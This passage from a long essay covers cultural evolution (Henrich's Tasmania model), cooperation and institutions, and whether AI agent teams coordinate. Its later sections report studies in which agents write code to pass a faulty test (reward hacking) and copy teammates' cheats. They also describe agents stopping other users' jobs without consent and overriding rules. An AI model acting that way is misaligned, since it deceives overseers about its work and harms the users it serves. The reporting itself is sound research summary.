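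*The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* still gives intelligence a key role in this theory, but as something spread thinly over many people and generations, whose combined efforts produce things more sophisticated than a single genius could invent. A recent simulation suggests that intelligence and culture also depend on each other. Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning*, simulated agents that had to learn which mushrooms were poisonous from features such as colour and spots. He varied how many of those features an agent could take in at once, then added one social learner to a population of 100 agents that learned only for themselves and compared its lifespan with that of an ordinary newcomer.

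Learning from others helped most at moderate capacity, because very limited agents had nothing worth copying and highly capable ones had little need to copy. In the simplest environments, adopting other agents' beliefs shortened the lives of low-capacity agents. The simulation covers a single task, and newborn agents inherit no knowledge, so knowledge doesn't accumulate across generations. But it suggests that some individual intelligence has to come first, because a population of poor learners has little to teach.

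### How a group can lose a skill

The Polar Inuit lost their kayaks in a sudden disaster. Henrich worked out in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) how a group could also lose skills gradually, simply by being too small.

Take N people learning a skill such as making nets, and give each a score z for how good they are. Everyone tries to copy the best person, whose score is z_h. Most learners fall short, typically by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are harder to copy. Learners also differ from one another because they make different guesses about what the expert is doing, and β measures the spread of those guesses. Henrich draws each learner's new score from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side, whose peak is at z_h − α. The change in the group's average skill then follows in three steps:

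1. The mean of a Gumbel distribution lies above its peak by εβ, where ε is about 0.577. The average learner therefore ends up at z_h − α + εβ.
2. The best of N people whose scores come from such a distribution is, on average, β ln N above the group's mean. A larger group has a better best person to copy.
3. Adding the expert's lead to the average learner's shortfall gives the change per generation, Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N).

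Copying losses lower the average by α every generation. The rest of the formula raises it, and does so more strongly when the group is large or when learners' guesses vary more. Variation helps because a few mistakes turn out to be improvements.

Setting the change in average skill per generation to zero gives the smallest group that can keep a skill, N* = exp(α/β − ε). The table shows this critical size for skills of different difficulty, and the change per generation for two groups.

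| Difficulty, α/β | Critical number of learners | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 800 learners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 227 | +2.87β | +1.26β |
| 7 | 616 | +1.87β | +0.26β |
| 8 | about 1,670 | +0.87β | −0.74β |
| 9 | about 4,550 | −0.13β | −1.74β |

At a difficulty of 6, only about one learner in 400 does better than the expert. A group of 227 therefore has at least one such learner in roughly 43% of generations, which on average just makes up for the generations that have none. In smaller groups the skill decays, even though each person is as bright and tries as hard as before.

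Population growth alone would be a poor explanation of modern technology, because the difficulty a population can sustain grows only with the logarithm of its number of learners. A pool of 800 learners can sustain a difficulty of up to about 7.3. Eight billion learners, if all of them could copy the best person alive, could sustain about 23.4, which is a little over three times the difficulty for ten million times as many people. Writing, schools and measuring instruments probably did more than population growth, because they reduce α.

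### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania. People reached it on foot about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut it off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these tools and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs, spear-throwers and sewn bark canoes.

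Some of the difference is due to losses. Bone tools in Tasmania go back at least 18,000 years. At the Rocky Cape site, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool 4,000 years ago, and by about 3,500 years ago the bone tools were gone. Fish bones disappear from sites all over the island by 3,800 years ago, and early European visitors reported that Tasmanians were disgusted by the thought of eating fish. Stone tools, meanwhile, became slightly finer.

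Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians when Europeans arrived. After excluding children and allowing for men and women learning different crafts, he gets about 1,000 learners for any one skill, or 800 if he also excludes older people unlikely to learn anything new. With that many learners, skills with a difficulty of 6 or 7 keep improving, while those with a difficulty of 8 or 9 decline. This fits what happened in Tasmania, where stone tools improved as bone tools disappeared. Before the sea rose, the pool of learners would have included people on the mainland, so harder skills could survive.

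The model fits the Tasmanian evidence less closely than it seems to, because nobody has measured α or β for a bone point or a fishing net. Henrich hoped that experimental archaeologists would do this. Until they do, tools are classed as hard to copy partly because the Tasmanians lost them.

Several archaeologists had argued that Tasmanians gave up things that weren't worth having, since seals and mutton birds may have been better food than fish, and grease may have kept out the cold better than clothing. One proposed that the fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, and that Tasmanians had never fished. Henrich replied that an explanation based on climate should apply to other people in similar climates, and compared the Tasmanians with the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. The Ona and Yahgan lived ten degrees further south, in a similarly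 cold and windy maritime climate, and hunted similar animals. But they had bows, seal nets, several kinds of barbed spear, fishing lines, sewn robes and proper canoes. There were also at least twice as many of them as Tasmanians, and they were in contact with larger groups to the north.

This comparison makes it unlikely that Tasmanians rejected all the tools on the list because of the weather. It gives the model only limited support, because it is a single pair of cases and the Fuegians and Tasmanians differed in history as well as population size.

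### The argument over population size

In a 2016 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard, Richard Cosgrove and Wil Roebroeks criticized Henrich's model and a related one by Adam Powell and colleagues. They argued that population size matters in these models only under implausible conditions, and that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence contradicts the models' predictions.

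One condition, that everybody copies the most skilled person in the population, is implausible because children in foraging societies learn a great deal from their parents. Henrich had tried to deal with this in 2004 by supposing that people copy the best person a proportion p of the time and their parents otherwise. He calculated that the change in skill then becomes p[−α + β(ε + ln N)], so skill changes more slowly but the critical group size stays the same.

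That calculation works only if children end up, on average, as skilled as their parents. If copying a parent loses as much as copying an expert does, parental teaching reduces the benefit of a large group without reducing the loss. With the spread of skill otherwise unchanged, the critical size becomes exp((α/β − ε)/p). For a difficulty of 6 and half of all learning from parents, the critical size rises from 227 to about 51,000, more than most foraging populations ever had. Real children often learn the basics at home and then improve by watching experts, so the true critical size is probably between these figures. So large a gap supports the critics' complaint that the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

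The evidence from living and recent societies is split on whether larger populations have more complex toolkits. Collard and his co-workers found that hunter-gatherers' toolkits vary with the risk of food running out, for which climate is a rough guide, but not with population. Michelle Kline and Boyd, in a 2010 study of ten island societies in Oceania, found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tool and more complex ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Ten societies is a small sample, and Hawaii's population is far larger than the others.

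Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied to the critique in the same year. They pointed out that N is the number of people who learn from one another, which can be much larger than a single group if that group trades and marries with its neighbours. Counting the members of one band of foragers therefore doesn't test the theory. Counting an island's population comes closer to a test, because the sea limits contact with outsiders. Vaesen and his co-authors weren't persuaded, and called the Tasmanian effect a red herring.

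The reply is fair, since Henrich had defined N that way in 2004. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because almost nobody has counted the people a forager could learn from. It seems safe to conclude that isolation can cause a group to lose its more difficult skills. It is still unclear whether population size explains much of the differences between societies' toolkits.

### The collective brain

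Michael Muthukrishna and Henrich call a population whose members learn from one another a "collective brain". How much it invents depends on how many people are in contact (N), how accurately they copy (α) and how much they vary in what they try (β). Brilliant people help, but mostly by recombining ideas they learned from others.

*The origins of human cumulative culture* applies a similar idea to early *Homo sapiens*, proposing that technology changed faster in Africa during the Middle and Late Stone Ages because large, fluid networks of forager groups exchanged people as well as tools and ideas. The University of Cambridge describes research in *Nature* that is consistent with this. From around 70,000 years ago, people in Africa began living in kinds of habitat they had not used before, including equatorial forest and the Sahara. The researchers suggest that long-distance social networks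 may have caused this by letting people exchange more knowledge.

Inventions could also have caused population growth, rather than the reverse. *Greater than the sum of its parts*, a modelling study of contact between populations, finds that bursts of innovation can follow migration or an invention that lets the land support more people. It leaves open whether population growth or invention came first in the Palaeolithic. A population that grew because of its inventions would look much the same in the archaeological record as one that grew for some other reason.

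If population size and culture each affect the other, that could help explain why so much time passed between the settling of the continents and the first furnace. *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* explains that this feedback can create two stable states, a small population with little culture and a large one with a lot. A population could stay in the small state for a very long time and then change quickly once something pushed it past the tipping point, without any change in the brain. Nobody has shown that this happened before farming.

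A collective brain, unlike a single clever animal, can lose skills when some of its members die. When people specialise, the group can know more as a whole, but fewer people then know each technique. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* reports a model by Ben-Oren and colleagues in which specialisation enlarged a population's repertoire but could make the population more vulnerable to a sharp fall in numbers. The Polar Inuit lost the ability to build kayaks after one epidemic. An industrial society has far more knowledge to lose, though its libraries can preserve some of it.

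### How much faster culture made the spread of humans

Perreault (2026), in *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion*, estimated how long the human expansion would have taken without culture. He used range maps for nearly 6,000 species of land mammal, grouped into genera, families and orders, to measure how the size of a group's range varies with its age, its number of species and the variety of its body sizes. From those relationships he estimated that an ordinary group of mammals would need about 88 million years and some 2,200 species to cover as much land as people do. Humans did it as one species in about 300,000 years, nearly 300 times as fast.

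According to Arizona State University's *How humans took over the planet*, people occupy about 132 million square kilometres (51 million square miles). The same press release gives the typical wild mammal a range of 64 square miles, which is smaller than Washington, D.C., and almost certainly an error. *The relationship between geographic range size and rates of species diversification* (Smyčka, Toszogyova and Storch, 2023) reports a median of 177,907 square kilometres (about 69,000 square miles), roughly a thousand times larger. By that figure, the human range is about 740 times that of the median mammal. *Data and scripts from: Most mammals do not wander* covers more than 4,000 land mammal species as they were before people noticeably reduced them, and only 260 of these lived on two continents and six on three or more.

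Humans spread by each people specialising in its own surroundings, much as separate species do, rather than by becoming all-rounders. According to Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain*, Kalahari foragers might not last long in Greenland, nor the Inuit in the Kalahari. Hamilton, Walker and Kempes (2020), in *Diversity begets diversity in mammal species and human cultures*, found that the range of a mammal species is on average about 250 times as large as the territory of a people with its own language and culture. Small territories can have causes other than specialisation, though. The same paper cites research in which political complexity predicts the distribution of such peoples better than the productivity of the land does.

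An earlier study, Perreault's *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012), supports the claim about speed. It compared rates of change in human technologies with rates of change in animals' bodies. Many cultural measurements cover short periods, which makes change look faster because brief spurts and reversals average out over longer ones. Culture still changed faster after Perreault corrected for this, and also after he allowed for differences in how quickly species breed.

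The figure of 88 million years is less certain than the general result. It comes from an average trend among mammals, and a species can spread faster than the average. Grey wolves cover half as much land as humans do, according to Scientific American, and they are a single species that is probably no more than about a million years old. The same kind of calculation would presumably give a figure of tens of millions of years for wolves too. Old groups of mammals also have large ranges partly because they have had more time to spread, which doesn't show that they needed that long to adapt.

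The comparison, together with the fact that all living people are less genetically diverse than some single populations of chimpanzees, shows that humans did not adapt to each new habitat mainly through their genes. It can't show what they used instead. Humans differ from other mammals in culture, but also in language, reasoning and how readily they cooperate with strangers, and any of these could explain why people depart from the mammalian trend. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Exeter and thinks culture was probably a key to human success, told Scientific American that the explanation could turn out to be cooperation, language, individual intellect or a mixture. Perreault includes "cooperative social norms" among the things that spread by social learning, so his estimate counts some of the effect of cooperation as an effect of culture.

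Comparisons among humans are more useful here, because they hold brains and language roughly constant. The Polar Inuit were the same people with the same minds before and after 1862, but the people they could learn from had changed. This is evidence that culture, given a human mind, makes a large difference to what people can do, but it doesn't explain why other animals never built up a culture of the same kind. Chimpanzees have traditions, but Boyd and colleagues found no convincing case in any other species of traditions that built up step by step into something too complex for an individual to learn alone. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* introduces work by Denton and colleagues, who suggest that several barriers stand in the way of accumulation, which would explain why it is so rare. Whatever got human ancestors past those barriers, whether language,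 better memory or a greater tolerance for company, also has a claim to be the source of the human advantage.

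## Cooperation and institutions as the source, and whether AI agents can have them

The psychologist Michael Tomasello believes that human ancestors got past those barriers by working together in a new way. Historians and economists similarly attribute the fastest growth in human power, which came in the last few thousand years, to cooperation among strangers and the institutions that let strangers trust one another.

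### Shared intentionality

Tomasello uses the term "shared intentionality" for what sets people apart, which is their ability to take on a goal together, attend to the same things, and know that they are all doing so. In *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022) use this idea to explain why chimpanzee traditions don't build on one another.

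In experiments by Daniel Haun and colleagues, chimpanzees that had already solved a problem in one way watched three others solve it differently. They kept to their own method even when the other one would have earned them more, while children switched. In a group that learns like the chimpanzees, the first workable technique spreads to everybody, and when someone later finds a better one, nobody adopts it.

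Teaching can end the deadlock, because a teacher shows a better method to people who weren't looking for one. But it takes up the teacher's time, and O'Madagain and Tomasello argue that hunting together made this worthwhile. By about 400,000 years ago some human ancestors were hunting together. If the only prey is too big for one hunter, each hunter needs a capable partner in order to eat, and so has good reason to train one. Stone tools that are very hard to learn to make by watching date from the same broad period, as do stone points fixed to wooden shafts.

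Modern humans added rules that a whole group enforces, and language for stating them. With language, a teacher can explain how to gut flatfish in general instead of showing a pupil how to gut each species. Finally, people began giving reasons, which let them choose between techniques by comparing the arguments for each. O'Madagain and Tomasello think giving reasons produced the rapid innovation of the last tens of thousands of years. Boyd and colleagues put less weight on reasons because they think techniques can improve even when hardly anyone understands them.

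There is little evidence for the early part of this history. A tool that is hard to copy suggests that its makers were taught, but Tomasello "speculates", in the paper's word, that group hunting led to joint goals and joint attention. *The origins of human cumulative culture* instead attributes the difference between humans and chimpanzees to social life. Chimpanzees can imitate well enough, but dominant animals rarely let others watch them up close. A male chimpanzee may see about 20 adult males use tools in his lifetime, while a hunter-gatherer may see over 300.

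Foragers also cooperate well beyond their families. In the Kalahari, a Ju/'hoan forager may keep up to 15 exchange partners, some as far as 160 kilometres away. About 70% of people's possessions come from these exchanges. However this kind of cooperation originated, it doesn't need a state or a market, so it could have helped foragers settle the continents.

### Cooperation among strangers

In *Sapiens*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that humans rule the planet because they can cooperate flexibly with any number of strangers. Acquaintance and gossip hold together groups of up to about 150 people. Larger groups depend on shared belief in things that exist only because people believe in them, such as money, nations and companies.

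Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, argues in *Ultrasociety* that such groups grew because of war, as societies whose members cooperated poorly lost to those whose members cooperated well. In 2022 he and his colleagues tested 17 possible causes of this growth against a large historical database. More productive farming and new military technology, especially cavalry and iron weapons, best predicted the growth of large, complex societies. This supports the role of war, but it also suggests that large-scale cooperation was partly an effect of better tools.

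The economist Douglass North used institutions, which he defined as the rules of the game in a society, to explain why people keep a promise to a stranger even when they would gain by breaking it. Shared belief doesn't explain this.

Suppose ten people each need ten different goods a year, including a pot, a net and a bow. Staying skilled at one craft takes 100 hours of practice a year, and making each item takes another 10. Someone who makes everything alone spends 10 × (100 + 10) = 1,100 hours. If each person practises one craft and makes ten of the same item, nine of them for the others, each spends 100 + 10 × 10 = 200 hours. Everyone has the same goods as before and saves 900 hours a year without becoming more intelligent.

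A potter who makes only her own pot, but still collects nine goods from the others, spends 110 hours instead of 200. If everyone does that, each person has to make the other nine goods alone and is back to 1,100 hours. The others may also refuse to trade with a potter who cheats, which would add 900 hours to her work the next year. Cheating saves her 90 hours, so it saves time overall only if the chance of a refusal is below 10%. In a small camp, her reputation makes a refusal nearly certain. In a city of a million strangers, the chance may be far below 10%, but courts and credit records can raise it again.

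Enforceable promises also let people pool money. In 1602 the Dutch East India Company raised about 6.4 million guilders, with more than 1,100 investors in Amsterdam alone, including a housemaid. A state can also borrow more by binding itself to repay. North and Barry Weingast studied England after 1688, when Parliament took control of royal finances and lenders had more reason to expect repayment. Government debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years, and within about a decade the state was borrowing at much lower interest. It spent most of the money on war with France. The economic historian Gregory Clark later found no matching change in the returns on private investments, so the effect on the state's power is clearer than the effect on the economy.

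The economist Glen Weyl, of Microsoft Research, thinks that institutions are already a superintelligence. In a talk reported in Harvard's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures have capabilities that individuals lack. His example is postwar Japanese factories, where workers who received well-chosen information about the whole production process could improve their own step.

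If intelligence means the reasoning of a single mind, a car company has none, but it is still more capable than any of its engineers. Weyl's comparison is a useful reminder that people already live alongside very powerful things that no individual fully controls. But the people in a corporation can refuse an order, resign or talk to a newspaper, and an organisation of AI agents might lack that check. Weyl similarly worries that digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because they lose the feedback that keeps them stable.

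### Ants and divided countries

Ants are a counterexample to the idea that large-scale cooperation is enough to produce the human advantage, because they cooperate in huge numbers but have never smelted metal. Argentine ants form a supercolony along some 6,000 kilometres of southern European coast, and leafcutter ants farm fungus in colonies of millions. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) notes that competing scent trails lead a colony to rational decisions about where to forage, using what individual ants know.

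Harari replies that ants cooperate rigidly, and mostly with relatives, while people can reorganise themselves. An ant colony, for example, can't replace its queen with an elected council. But he concedes a good deal here, because something has to make human cooperation flexible, and the likely candidates are language, learning and reasoning in individual people. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues observe that members of a collective often become simpler as it evolves, since simpler units are easier to control. Large numbers and a division of labour evidently don't produce technology unless the members are capable too.

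Divided countries are a cleaner test, because the people on both sides start with similar minds and a similar culture. Korea, one of the examples Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use in *Why Nations Fail*, was a single country until 1945, with most of its heavy industry in the north. The Bank of Korea now estimates that income per person in North Korea is about a thirtieth of the South's. Sanctions and different allies explain some of the gap. But intelligence and inherited culture seem unlikely to explain much of it, so most of it probably comes from how the two states organise people.

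But even North Korea dams rivers, mines coal and builds nuclear weapons. Its people have much less power over their environment than South Koreans do, but vastly more than any chimpanzee. Institutions seem to explain large differences among human societies, but the ability to live under institutions needs another explanation, perhaps of the kind Tomasello offers.

### Why AI agents might coordinate better than people

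An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using software tools or machines. Companies already run agents in teams, and there are good reasons to expect these teams to coordinate better than people do.

One difference from people is that agents can be identical copies. In the example of the ten crafts, specialisation helped because it saved each person from practising ten skills. Copies of an AI model start with all the model's skills, so each could make all ten goods in 100 hours without trading or having to trust anyone. Agents can also exchange in seconds information that people would need a week of meetings to share. If all the copies have the same goal, they have no motive to cheat one another. An agent might also inspect another's code before relying on it.

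Each of these advantages is limited. An agent that reads another's code still has to know that this is the code being run, and much of an AI model is billions of numbers whose effects nobody can reliably predict by reading them. Copies of a model share their training but not necessarily a goal. If one copy represents a buyer and another represents the seller, they will bargain against each other.

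Even excellent coordination might give AI systems a smaller lead over people than it gave people over other animals, because people already have firms and armies, while other animals, such as chimpanzees, had nothing like them. But a well-coordinated group of agents could become powerful even if none of them was cleverer than a competent person, and testing models one at a time would then give people little warning.

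*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites several successes by teams of AI agents. A large number of agents working together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and teams were more effective than single agents in simulated consulting and software firms. The paper also cites research showing that a single agent often matches a team of identical ones, and a comparison of 260 set-ups in which coordination lowered accuracy on tasks with sequential steps.

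### Copies that leave the problem to someone else

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of nine on the same jobs. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders. All nine ran on the same Anthropic model, so the experiment tests fairly directly how well copies work together. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 synthetic patient records to work from, and the researchers then tested the program on another 100, of which 28 had sepsis.

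The instructions set two conflicting targets. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500. Catching 95% of cases means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average to $1,445. The budget allows only 14 treatments, which would catch at most half the cases.

The teams put more weight on saving money than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and no more than about 5 for two older or smaller models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17.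 A model's general ability was therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies would behave.

The transcripts suggest that teams did worse because their agents tended to stick to their own part of the program. They were less likely to test the whole program or to fix it when they saw that it was missing patients. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these behaviours, the single agent's average advantage on the sepsis job fell from 24 points to 4. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news job.

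Neither a group chat nor having agents review one another's work reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and for one coder to be responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code.

A program that missed more sepsis cases also cost less, so the teams chose a different balance between the two targets and were not necessarily incompetent. But the results are evidence against the idea that copies act as one mind. Each agent had its own instructions and conversation, and none took responsibility for the overall result, as can happen in a human organisation.

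### Agents that work for different people

*Worse Together* tested agents whose users made competing requests for a shared resource. Paliskara and colleagues built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared a single agent serving all the users with teams in which each user had their own agent. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5.

| What the users shared | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that could message one another | Separate agents with the best remedy |
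| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A computing budget | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent in groups of 4 and 8 |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| A clinic's calendar | 84% | 71% | 95% |

The first two rows show the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible value. The third shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who gave up that slot got a new appointment. In the fourth setting, where people shared food orders and travel bookings, the single agent honoured a user's particular request about twice as often as the teams did.

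The teams failed in different ways. With the computing budget, many agents never did anything. In groups of four, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5 agents acted, compared with 10% in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank one another's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 agents never did this, though runs in which agents interfered with one another's jobs usually scored higher.

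Fast communication helped less than one might expect. In the food orders and bookings, the agent that finalised the order nearly always received the user's request, but in a third to half of cases it went ahead before the message had reached its working context. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they couldn't message one another (81%) than when they could (70%), perhaps because they still had shared patient notes.

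The remedies amount to small institutions. For the computing budget, the remedy was a team leader who ranked jobs by value. At the clinic, it was mainly a standing rule against fobbing off urgent patients. For the orders, it was a software check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The check fixed 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had failed, while simply running them again fixed 46%. A leader made almost no difference there, so a remedy for one setting may be useless in another. Claude teams handling the orders and bookings improved when they got written rules against overriding one another's choices and against checking out early, but they still did much worse than the single agent, and some agents kept overriding others despite the rules.

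Paliskara and colleagues didn't test teams of people, so the experiments can't show whether agents coordinate better or worse than people do. They do suggest that one agent can sometimes avoid the coordination problem by handling everyone's requests, which no human clerk could do for a whole city. But that agent would need room for all the information, and everyone would have to trust it.

### How cheating spreads

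A group also needs its members to follow rules when nobody is forcing them to. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, but 7% of agents working alone did so.

In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of those who saw that it had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When Vaid added an AI reviewer, the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

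Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. It reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. In a smaller experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

These agents respond to what their group seems to approve of, which is how norms work among people. A useful technique might spread just as quickly. The trouble was that the approval came from a faulty check, and honest agents could complain but couldn't punish anyone.

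The effect may also be narrower than it appears from the main figures. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem of the same kind. In the networks, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on the next problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

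### Businesses run by AI

An agent in charge of a shop has to deal with landlords, suppliers, customers and city officials. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has put AI agents in charge of shops several times. In 2025 Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated store in Anthropic's office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the test as close to success, with some curious failures. Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, said the business was doing well within six months (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026). But Wall Street Journal reporters talked one AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026).

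In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a gift shop in San Francisco called Andon Market and put Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, in charge. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. After 13 days, *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name on the shop's website, reported growing revenue, deals with local artists and a new book club, but also suppliers who didn't reply.

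The shop lost about $38,000 to $40,000 of the $100,000 that Luna started with. Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, reports that just under $62,000 was left, and Slashdot quotes a reporter who saw a figure of $60,000 on the screens in the shop, where Andon Labs publishes the accounts, as it also does on its website. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) puts the loss at $62,000 in four months, almost certainly because it mistakes the money left for the money lost. Luna had sold some 800 items for about $25,000, and the computing power to run it cost about $26,000.

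Some of the mistakes were poor judgement. Luna priced a book at $48 when the label underneath gave the normal price as $25. It also chose to have no price tags, so that customers would have to ask it for each price by phone, but the staff overruled it and put tags on everything. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of an AI-run café in Stockholm, where the AI manager ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

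Other failures had more to do with institutions. After four months Luna still had no permit for the shop's awning and sign, and a clerk told reporters that a human manager would have got one long ago. The clerk also said, in an interview that Slashdot quotes, that it was "almost like I'm running the store".

Andon Market is weak evidence about what AI can do in business. Plenty of new shops lose money in their first months, and nobody ran a similar shop under a human manager for comparison. Front-page publicity also brought in customers that an ordinary shop wouldn't have had. Without the computing bill, the loss would have been about $12,000 to $14,000, and that bill should shrink as AI gets cheaper. The shop is better evidence about which parts of the business still needed a person.

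### Ownership, legal standing and authority

Andon Market's website calls Luna, the AI agent that runs the shop, its "Owner", but Luna legally owns nothing. The founders of Andon Labs signed the lease, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, and Andon Labs formally employs the staff, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*. In August Luna decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, though Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, adds that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder. Luna could only recommend the dismissal, which people reviewed and carried out, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*.

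Better skills wouldn't have changed any of this. To own a building, a person or company needs a title that courts will defend. To make a binding contract, they need legal standing, so that the other side has someone to sue. A manager has authority only while other people act on the manager's decisions. An AI system has no legal standing of its own in the United States, and Utah and Idaho have passed laws to keep it that way.

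AI systems can still use these institutions through people and firms. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, two computer programs can form a contract even if no person reviews it, but the contract binds the people or companies that use the programs. Those people or companies are also responsible for what the programs do. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

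The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that an AI could get closer to ownership than this. A person would set up a limited liability company, write an agreement that commits it to follow a program's decisions, and then leave, so the company has no human members. Other lawyers doubt that this would work, partly because many state laws dissolve a company that has no members for long. A willing owner can give an AI most of the same control by doing what it recommends, so whether the arrangement is legal may hardly matter.

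Requiring a human signature therefore protects human control only if the person might refuse to sign. At Andon Market, the staff ignored Luna's requests about price tags, and one clerk sometimes ignores its requests to check the back room because he doesn't want to leave customers unattended. Refusing would be much harder in a firm whose managers no longer understood the business well enough to run it without the AI.

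Legal control over an organisation can also lag far behind the organisation's power. By the early nineteenth century the English East India Company, which existed only by permission of the British state, had an army about twice the size of Britain's own. Parliament took away its territories in 1858, after a rebellion that began among the company's soldiers. The transfer worked because the company's officials and officers accepted it and went on to serve the Crown.

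## The human body as a source, and whether machines can do without one

Courts, firms and armies change the physical world only when somebody carries out their decisions. For most of history that took human hands, and some people think much of the human advantage comes from the body.

The practical claim about the human body is that free hands, a precise grip and a life on land, where fire is possible, let intelligence affect the world. A separate, cognitive claim is that thought itself depends on sensing and acting. If only the practical claim is true, an AI system in a data centre could reason as well as any engineer and would just need machines or people to act for it. If the cognitive claim is true, a system without a body could not be generally intelligent.

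### Hands, throwing and fire

Aristotle reports that Anaxagoras thought humans were the most intelligent animals because they had hands. Aristotle believed the reverse, that nature gave hands to the animal clever enough to use them. In many modern accounts, hands and intelligence each favoured the evolution of the other. Upright walking freed the hands to carry and make things, which made cleverness more useful, and a cleverer ancestor gained more from better hands. Pinker defends roughly this view in *How the Mind Works*.

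The human thumb is long compared with the fingers, so its pad can press firmly against the fingertips and hold a needle or a stone flake. A chimpanzee's long fingers and short thumb suit hanging from branches but make for a clumsy pinch. People can also throw a stone or a spear to injure a dangerous animal from outside its reach. In 2013 Neil Roach and colleagues, who had recorded baseball players' movements, reported that the human shoulder stores energy like stretched elastic as the arm goes back. Chimpanzees are stronger for their size but throw only about a third as fast as a twelve-year-old pitcher.

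Fire may also have helped the human brain to evolve. The brain is about 2% of a person's weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. The primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that cooking allowed *Homo erectus* to evolve a smaller gut and a larger brain nearly two million years ago, because cooked food is softer and provides more energy. Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel calculated in 2012 that an ape with a human-sized body and brain would have to spend over nine hours a day eating on a raw diet.

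The timing of the evidence is a problem for Wrangham's argument. The oldest widely accepted traces of fire at a human site are about a million years old, and the oldest good evidence that people could light a fire is about 400,000 years old. Brains had already grown a great deal before then. Wrangham could still be right, because small fires rarely leave traces, but slicing meat and pounding roots with stone tools also saves energy and may explain the earlier growth. Fire's later contribution is much less doubtful, since nobody can make pottery, glass or smelted metal without it.

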